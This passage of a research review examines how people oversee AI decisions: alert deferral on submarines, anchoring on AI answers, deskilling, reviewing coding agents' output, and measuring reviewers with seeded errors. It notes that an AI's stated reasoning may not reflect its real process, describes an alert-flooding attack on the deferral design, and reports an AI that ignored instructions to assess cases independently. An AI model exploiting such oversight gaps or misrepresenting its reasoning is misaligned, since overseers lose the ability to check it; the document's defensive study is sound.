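The system estimates cyber exposure, the likelihood that the submarine's current outside connections will lead to a real security incident, separately from the technician's workload. During routine communications, the technician has time and exposure is high, so the system should pass on more alerts. While the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, the technician has no time and exposure is low, so the system should hold back minor alerts. When workload and exposure are both high, the response depends on how important the alert is and whether the crew can contact shore. A system that used only workload might hold back alerts near the surface in crowded waters, where an intrusion could do the most damage.

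For each alert, the system chooses one of four levels of review:

1. The AI handles the alert and logs it.
2. The technician checks the riskiest step in the AI's explanation.
3. The technician checks the whole explanation.
4. Specialists on shore take the case, if the submarine can communicate.

A technician with time to spare gets more cases to review directly, which helps them stay in practice. A busy technician sees only the riskiest cases, shown as single steps from the AI's reasoning. This saves time, but Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. A technician who checks one plausible step could therefore approve a wrong conclusion.

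The proposal is untested. Its central claim, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis, is that the submarine's surroundings predict when people review alerts less well. They say the claim would be refuted if the surroundings added nothing to what the AI's own confidence already predicts. The proposal would then amount to ordinary deferral based on risk.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the rules estimate the load on the whole control room, so they would treat an exhausted technician on a quiet night as having plenty of capacity. Elsewhere, the design creates a security risk by including alert volume in its estimate of the technician's capacity, even though the rules leave out the volume of non-cyber alerts partly because an attacker might influence it. An attacker could trigger harmless alerts to make the technician seem busy, and the system would then hide more of the other alerts.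 Leaving alert volume out of that estimate too would be safer.

### Surprise, complacency and surveillance

An operator who misses a change in the automation may think the software is still doing a task it has handed back. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a test of remotely operated robot arms, warns that people unaware of a shift in control can briefly find the work harder and tense opposing muscles. The system should therefore announce each change and let the operator reverse it.

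Vogl also argues that detecting a high load does not show that a given response will help. Designers need separate evidence for the response, and rules for when help starts and ends. In Vogl's hypothetical example, a pilot's tracking gets worse during an approach to landing, and the system briefly postpones a minor reminder but does not take over the controls. If the sensors fail, the system should follow a plan made in advance, because missing data do not mean that the operator is fine.

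Adaptive help can also make operators complacent. When the AI handles more alerts by itself, a busy operator may start approving the rest without checking. Conklin and colleagues admit that their design creates this risk and require two safeguards. The system logs everything the AI handled alone, so that someone can later inspect its decisions to hide alerts from the technician. It also periodically makes the technician review cases the AI would otherwise have handled. These reviews take time, so they should come in quiet periods where possible, and the log is useful only if someone has time to read it.

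Body sensors also raise concerns about surveillance. An employer could use a record of someone's brain activity or heart rate to judge their health or decide whether to promote them. Roques and colleagues call recording such data ethically problematic and impractical. Logging every keystroke may be just as intrusive, whereas the length of a shared queue reveals little about any one person. If a system does need personal data, the employer should use the data only to adjust the work and delete them after the shift.

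### Breaks, rotation and duty limits

A team should get its rota right, including breaks, before building an adaptive system. Scheduled breaks don't require estimating anyone's mental state, and mistakes do little harm. An unnecessary break wastes a few minutes, while software that misjudges someone's workload may hide an alarm they needed.

Breaks require relief staff. The team of four reviewers receives 60 three-minute cases an hour. If one goes on a break without a replacement, the other three can handle exactly 60, which leaves no spare time, and the queue will grow. If everyone works for 30 minutes and then rests for 10, each person is available 75% of the time. Keeping four at work then takes 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3 people, so the team needs six members, or five plus some part-time cover.

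The right interval depends on the task. The baggage screening study is evidence against a strict 20-minute limit for active searching, since people who chose when to stop did just as well. For passive watching, Di Flumeri and colleagues saw controllers' vigilance scores fall by half in 45 minutes when the automation did nearly everything. But they calibrated the score by assuming that people were alert at the start of a dull 15-minute session and not at the end, so the score may partly reflect elapsed time. A cautious designer could start with 20 to 30 minutes for passive watching and extend it if operators still catch seeded errors at the end of a longer stint.

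Rotation gives people a different task instead of a rest. A screener might move from the X-ray images to searching bags by hand, which is probably a bigger relief than moving to another X-ray machine. But each new operator needs time to build situation awareness. If the outgoing operator stays for five minutes to explain what is happening, a 20-minute rotation needs 25% more staff time at that position, while a 60-minute rotation needs about 8% more. Very short stints may therefore take up more attention than they save, especially in air traffic control, where the newcomer has to understand a whole pattern of traffic.

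Duty limits cap the total time someone works in a shift, since short breaks may not prevent fatigue from building up over many hours. The rota also needs a plan for when an operator reaches a limit and nobody is free to take over, which is most likely on busy days. At the airport, the supervisor could slow the belt or close the lane until a relief screener arrives.

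## Keeping operators' judgement independent and practised

Breaks and workload limits do not keep a screener's judgement independent or practised. If the software's verdict is already on the screen, even a rested screener may be a poor check on it, looking at the bag just long enough to agree. After a year of this, the screener may also have become worse at judging bags without the software.

### When the machine answers first

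People who see someone else's answer before working out their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of this effect in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

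The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often. However, people also tend to check a more reliable product less.

People can also anchor on a human colleague's opinion, perhaps even more strongly. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed readings by an AI or by another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

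### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The obvious way to keep operators' judgement independent is to make them record it before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in two experiments with mock criminal cases, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In the first, 150 members of the public read witness statements and judged whether three defendants were guilty. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. People who gave their judgement before seeing that assessment were more accurate than those who gave it afterwards.

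That result shows that a wrong answer from an AI can distort someone's judgement. It doesn't show that people who have already decided will stick to their decision when the AI disagrees, because people made the more accurate judgements before they saw the AI's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied the final answers people gave with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion. Researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think.

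When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs chose correctly 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. But people with no AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so forcing removed less than half of the harm. Accuracy over all the questions barely changed (57% with forcing against 56% without), which implies that people did worse with forcing when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. The 27% combines all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it does not measure the effect of deciding first alone.

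### The heart-sound study

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether deciding before seeing the AI's answer would protect doctors from an AI that was breaking down. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half, assigned at random, saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

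The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had set it to answer correctly on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was failing.

Accuracy fell from about 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, while those who saw it first got 65%. The two groups' patterns over the whole session differed significantly (p = 0.037), but the gap on the last ten alone could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published averages and spreads). The study is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, and it does not support the researchers' prediction that deciding first would help.

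Participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer did not get significantly worse at those initial judgements. They lost accuracy when they changed their answers afterwards. On the last ten recordings, every change to agree with the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Participants' confidence in their own answers had fallen by the third set of ten, but their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI's. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

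The test was artificial because few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, though a slower failure might be even harder to notice. The mismatched pictures also make the last ten recordings hard to interpret. But in the second set, before the pictures changed, participants were already doing worse with the AI than without it.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when first answers are considered separately from final ones. Agudo's and Schlicker's participants gave good answers before they saw the AI's wrong one. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a similar problem among dermatologists, whose accuracy fell by 7% when the AI gave them wrong advice, even though they had all recorded an unaided answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs also failed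 to reduce bias in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Sometimes people who decide first have the opposite problem and ignore good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who decided first changed their answers in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. The table shows their final accuracy on the abnormalities that radiologists usually agree about:

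| | Saw the AI's answer first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, deciding first therefore helps only when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. If accepting an AI error does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, that threshold rises to about 95%. The differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance, so designers should repeat the calculation with figures from their own setting.

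This trade-off does not explain the heart-sound results, because the AI there was wrong so often that deciding first should have helped. The vets may have been more confident than Schlicker's participants, since they had a median of nine years' experience and nearly half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience. But experience made no difference to the results within the heart-sound study. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have mattered more, but nobody has yet varied it in an experiment like this one.

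When the AI is better than the person, deciding first can be a disadvantage. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. The doctors scored 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% if they answered first and then consulted an AI, and 85% if they consulted it from the start. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but doctors who consulted the AI from the start did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

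The AI in that trial may also have anchored on the doctor's answer. It was instructed to assess each case independently before considering that answer, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it had not. A designer who wants two independent opinions should generate the AI's answer before showing it the operator's.

### Using the first answer

If operators' first answers are good but their final answers are not, the system should store both. In a leftover design, the operator only clicks "agree" or "disagree", so the organisation can't tell whether the operator formed an opinion. When the system stores the first answer, a colleague can settle important disagreements between the operator and the AI without knowing which answer came from the AI.

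The stored answers can also expose a failing AI. Suppose doctors working alone classify 80% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, it and the doctors will agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of recordings. If its accuracy drops to 60%, they will agree on only 56%. One doctor who hears ten recordings would see disagreements rise from about three to about four, which is easy to miss. A hospital that pools 240 recordings from 24 doctors would see them rise from about 62 to 106.

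That would warn the hospital even if no individual doctor noticed anything. It works only if people record their answers before they see the AI's, because otherwise the AI's answers would anchor theirs and the two would keep agreeing. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to watch for malfunctions, because they can see more cases than a doctor who is treating patients under time pressure.

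Deciding before seeing the AI's answer need not take much longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no reliable difference in time, and in Everett's trial the average case took 688 seconds when the doctor answered first and 631 when the AI did. But deciding first does not help if operators learn to enter a quick guess and wait for the AI's answer. A team can check for this by comparing the accuracy of operators' first answers with the accuracy of people who work without the AI.

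### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Software can also help people decide without recommending an option. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), Miller argues that cognitive forcing does not go far enough. Even if software delays its recommendation, its explanation covers only the option it recommends, which is little help to someone considering another. Miller proposes that software give evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person.

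An airport screener, for example, may be unsure whether a dense object is a laptop battery or an explosive. A conventional system would display "threat: 83%". A system built on Miller's principle would list the features that fit a battery, those that fit an explosive, and those that fit neither. The screener has to weigh these features to reach an answer, and so gets some practice at making the judgement.

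There is little direct evidence that this produces better decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues on a related idea, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations, by contrast, can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

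Evidence on an operator's screen is more useful when the operator can easily check it. If an AI flags an invoice as a duplicate, it should show the other invoice, because the operator can compare the two in seconds. A coloured patch on a mammogram is less useful, since the radiologist still has to judge the tissue underneath. The software can also mislead operators by leaving evidence out, so they need access to the original material.

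Weighing evidence for several options takes time, so a team can handle fewer cases. It therefore makes most sense for difficult cases, where there is a real choice to make. If reviewers get 60 such cases an hour, they will probably go back to looking for the option with the longest list of evidence in its favour.

### Losing the skill

Operators' independent judgement is of little use if it has become poor. Bainbridge argued that skills fade when people only monitor, and a study of colonoscopy suggests that this may happen quickly with AI. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the live video.

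*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI at the end of 2021. After the introduction, doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others. In the examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

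The doctors were experienced, so a fall of this size is worrying. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although such tools are meant to raise detection. That makes a change in the patients or the working conditions more plausible.

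Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and looked less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A study could distinguish the two by following the same doctors for longer and switching the tool off for a while.

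### Reserving cases for unaided work

A protected-workload design should keep some practice in the job without waiting for proof that skills decline. The simplest way is to hide the AI's answer on a share of real cases. The system should pick these cases at random, because otherwise operators will practise only on the kinds that are difficult for the AI.

Working without AI takes more staff time. Suppose a team of four handles 60 cases an hour, and each case takes three minutes with AI or five without. If the team handles one case in ten without AI, those six cases add 12 minutes, so the hourly work rises from 180 minutes to 192, and utilisation from 75% to 80%. A manager who doesn't plan for the extra time will probably cancel the unaided work on the first busy day.

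Withholding the AI from some cases also raises an ethical problem if the AI improves decisions, because the people in those cases may get worse ones. Having operators decide before they see the AI's answer avoids this, since they practise on the case and still see the answer before the decision takes effect. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this practice might preserve diagnostic skill, although deciding first did not improve accuracy in their experiment. Deciding first is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, where the doctor and the software watch the same live video.

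Operators also need feedback on their practice. An operator who judges cases alone but never learns the outcomes may only become more confident in the same mistakes. This is one reason to score the role for learning as well as knowledge.

Bainbridge suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, though not for rehearsing fast responses. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she thought training should also teach general strategies for diagnosing problems.

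A simulator for people who review an AI's decisions can be just a collection of old cases with known outcomes. It can include errors that a reviewer might otherwise see once in five years, and give immediate feedback. But it cannot fully replace unaided work on real cases, because people behave differently in an exercise. In the test with inserted mammograms, for example, radiologists missed fewer cancers when they knew they were in a study.

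### Shortcuts with coding agents

Programmers who supervise coding agents often have no chance to decide first, because the agent has already written the code when they begin to review it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they cope. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. They rarely watched an agent as it worked. When they reviewed the result, many relied on one or more of these shortcuts:

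- reading the agent's plan and assuming that the agent had followed it
- treating code as correct if it passed the tests
- skimming the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well

The last is the most dangerous, because it removes the check where the developer is least able to spot a mistake. One developer added a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line of the code, and all of it "looked legit".

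Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents produce more code than people can read closely. Developers also have to review the code again after each correction, in case the agent has changed something else. Some were stricter with code for existing systems, and one read and approved every line. The study is based on interviews and did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so practices elsewhere may differ.

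### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what such checking misses. Thirty-six people, mostly intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

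One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds, so a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance when the total should have been zero. Running the task's example might not reveal this bug, and testing a cancelled charge wouldn't either. To find it, the programmer had to read the code closely or think to test a refund.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. The table shows how far programmers got:

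| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, for a total of 28, and left the other 43 unfixed. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, programmers did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they had the evidence but misread it.

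In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the programmers also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. An "Are you sure?" prompt would therefore have stopped few of these mistakes.

Time spent on the task was a better guide to whether people dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so making people take longer might not have the same effect.

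Programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, but no more frequent. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the second figure is very uncertain.

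The tasks were small, and the researchers planted the defects, some much harder to find than others. The overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence about professional work on large programs. The stages at which checking failed are more useful because they suggest where a designer could help.

Programmers can't write their own version of everything an agent produces, but before it starts they could write down a few test cases from the requirements, such as a charge with an equal refund, along with the correct results. The agent's code then can't influence the choice of those tests. The interface could also list the requirements that no test covers, so that passing the tests doesn't look like proof that everything works. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend highlighting untested requirements but did not test any remedy.

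Choosing good tests still takes programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that relies on developers to check agents' code should therefore give them time to keep writing some code themselves.

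## Testing whether operators can do the job

Practice keeps operators' skills from fading, but it doesn't prove that those skills are good enough. An organisation has to test that with the people, the AI and the workload together. It should start with the cheapest test, since a design that fails on paper isn't worth building a simulator for:

1. In a desk analysis, the team estimates workloads and error rates from assumptions and existing data.
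2. In a simulation, real operators handle realistic cases, including some where the AI fails.
3. In a limited live trial, they handle a small share of the real work.
4. After the launch, continuing checks measure whether they still perform as well as they did in the trial.

### Giving a person an error probability

Human reliability analysis, which engineers developed largely for nuclear plants, treats a person's errors like equipment failures. An analyst divides a task into steps, gives each step an error probability and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure. The analyst then combines these probabilities with the equipment's failure rates.

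For an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors, the calculation is short:

remaining errors = 2% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.4% of cases

In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 200 errors and 40 of them get past the reviewer. A second reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors will in practice miss more than 20% of those 40, because people tend to miss the same things and the errors the first reviewer missed are harder than average. THERP, one of the best-known methods of human reliability analysis, adjusts for this. If someone normally misses 20% of errors but is highly dependent on a colleague, their chance of missing what the colleague missed is, under THERP, (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 60%. That would leave 24 errors, compared with 8 if the second reviewer missed only 20% of the 40.

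In an extreme case from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated a video about cell division in which the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although an AI judge flagged it. A thirteenth rater with a similar background would probably have missed the error too, but a biologist might have caught it. A second reviewer therefore helps most if they know something the first doesn't, or see different evidence.

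AI reviewers also share blind spots. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several reviewers check the same work.

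The main criticism of human reliability analysis is that people don't have fixed error rates. A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on how busy they are, how rare errors have become and how much they trust the AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches 40% of them instead of 80%. An analyst who still assumed 80% would predict that 0.1% of cases end up wrong, but the true figure would be 0.3%. This is only a quarter lower than the original 0.4%, even though the AI makes 75% fewer errors.

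Even when there is good reason to distrust any single figure from a simulation, it can still show which assumptions matter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases flagged by the AI, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors in those cases, and 21 did if they corrected all of them. Raising the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 60% to 100% had the same effect. An agency in that position therefore has as much reason to measure how well its reviewers correct errors as how well its AI flags them.

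### How much review an AI system needs

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question, for example, was whether an intensive care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, so the overall share of correct audits is:

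share correct = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of audits the AI keeps, a is its accuracy on those, and h is the clinicians' accuracy on the rest. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the audits, then tested that threshold on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the 76% target. The table gives results for three systems.

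| AI system | Correct without review | Audits sent to clinicians | Lowest clinician accuracy at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Fails at any accuracy |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, so clinicians could safely accept more of its answers without review. A hospital with 1,000 audits to do and enough clinician time to review 350 could use Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4.

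GLM-5.2 looked like the best choice because it had the highest accuracy of the three and needed the least review. With the clinicians' help, it got an estimated 76.2% right, just above the target, so a team that looked only at the estimate would have launched it. But the lower end of the interval was 72.5%, which is below the target.

The exact gap between 39.2% and 29.6% is not very informative. The systems state their confidence in round numbers, so a threshold can often move only in large steps, and both systems ended up well above the target. Because of these steps, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed a 61.9% review rate and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, even though Qwen was equally accurate and better at ranking its own answers.

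The larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, and they acknowledge that the audits an AI is unsure about may be harder for people too. If clinicians got only 75% of those audits right, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would fail. The next step is therefore to measure how many of those audits clinicians get right.

### Measuring operators in a simulation

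The simulation should be run with the people who will do the job, including new staff, not the engineers who built the system. They should work a full shift with at least one very busy hour, and at some point the AI should begin to fail without triggering an alert. Testers usually have to make errors more frequent than in real work, because collecting enough of them would otherwise take days. But people catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones, so the team should treat the detection rate in a simulation as a best case.

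Most teams will also want to know how hard the work is. They usually measure this with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap, and it can reveal that a job feels exhausting even when the results look fine. However, *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that people fill it in after the task, so one rating for a whole shift won't identify the ten minutes when the operator was overwhelmed. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats a warning that a combined score can hide what caused the load. A tedious job and a frantic one might get the same total. Taylor (2026) found in *Tipping the Scales* that the performance scale also confuses people, because it runs in the opposite direction from what they expect.

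Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, which is that researchers don't agree on what mental workload is. They cite a review that found 68 definitions. In their own experiment, they found little evidence that the NASA-TLX agreed with another workload questionnaire or responded to differences that designers care about. Matthews et al. (2019) suggest that such ratings may reflect how operators see themselves and be only loosely connected to how they process the task. It is still worth asking operators what is wrong when the score is bad, but a good score isn't evidence that they catch errors.

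A secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, measures spare attention more directly. Slow responses suggest that the main job leaves little attention free. But the task adds work, and some people will neglect the tone while others neglect the main job. The task may also test the wrong kind of attention. Babaei and colleagues describe a theory that seeing and hearing draw on separate resources. If so, a reviewer who has no time to look at anything else might still respond quickly to a sound.

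Testers can assess situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "Which car has been waiting longest?" These probes can expose an operator who is pressing the right buttons without following what is going on. However, operators who expect questions may start memorising details they don't need, and others may fail to recall a number but know where to find it. Testers also can't use this method during a real emergency, because they can't pause it.

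Review time is easy to record, and a very short time can reveal inadequate checking, because nobody can read a ten-page contract in eight seconds. A long time is weaker evidence of careful checking, since the operator may have been doing something else. A team also needs to know how much checking is enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial drafts, each containing one wrong figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a team could test its own reviewers with planted errors and different amounts of time.

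### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer rejects 16 of the errors, plus 4 correct cases by mistake. Another reviewer reads nothing and rejects 20 cases at random, catching fewer than one error on average. Both reviewers approve 98% of cases and override 2%.

Overload may not show up in these figures either. Naito points out that when institutions have more to review than they can handle, reviewers keep approving applications and reporting the same throughput, but they may decide whole batches at once or go by the applicant's reputation.

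Counting how often people change their answers can also be a misleading test of whether they notice an AI's errors, because someone who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change an answer they gave before seeing the AI's. Dong and colleagues had their 12 raters score videos alone, then showed them the AI's scores and let them revise their own. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Raters revised their own scores 21% of the time when the AI's score was one of these planted errors and 17% of the time when it was correct. Those rates are close, but when asked how far they agreed with the AI, the raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct scores.

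Those two percentages are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and a team needs both. Someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. In the signal detection formulas, the raters' two rates give:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = 1.13
- threshold: c = −½ (z(0.44) + z(0.10)) = 0.72

The raters had modest sensitivity and a high threshold for objecting. With the same sensitivity and a threshold of zero, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to 29% of the correct scores. In 1,000 cases with 20 errors, they would have caught about 14 errors instead of 9 and raised about 180 more false alarms. Telling reviewers to be stricter lowers their threshold. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, they need better evidence, more time or more training.

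### Seeded errors at airports

A team can calculate a detection rate from seeded errors, but not from ordinary records, which leave out the errors that nobody found.

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US checkpoints would soon use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works at one European airport:

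1. The software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to about 3% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects something presses a button.
3. The system immediately says whether the threat was artificial.
4. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

The system also records whether the screener caught each artificial threat. The artificial threats give screeners regular feedback and let them see threats more often, which should help them notice real ones. The records can also show when screeners get worse during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on.

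Seeded threats are a useful measure only if they predict how people deal with real ones. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' results on about 1.2 million seeded threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on seeded threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the seeded ones.

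One possible reason is that some artificial threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found this kind of flaw in about one image in six, but estimated that it raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered much more, as detection was about ten points lower when they left out the nearly empty bags and trays. Real attackers would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport that inserts threats into bags at random will overestimate its chances of stopping them.

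The airport's system could not measure false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. A team that reviews an AI's decisions can measure false alarms by mixing in some decisions it knows are correct and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a team seeds 60 errors and its reviewers catch 48, or 80%. The true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is:

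(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 48 of 60 errors in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 68% to 88%. If the safety calculation assumes that they catch at least 75%, this test hasn't confirmed it. With 192 caught out of 240, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%, and its lower end would still be just below 75%.

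The team of four that reviews 60 cases an hour could also review 1.2 seeded errors an hour, equal to 2% of its cases. At three minutes each, these would raise utilisation from 75% to 76.5%, which is manageable. In 50 hours the team would review 60 seeded errors, but that is only 15 per reviewer. For someone who catches 12 of 15, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 55% to 93%, which is too wide for a manager to fairly use the result to discipline or reward them.

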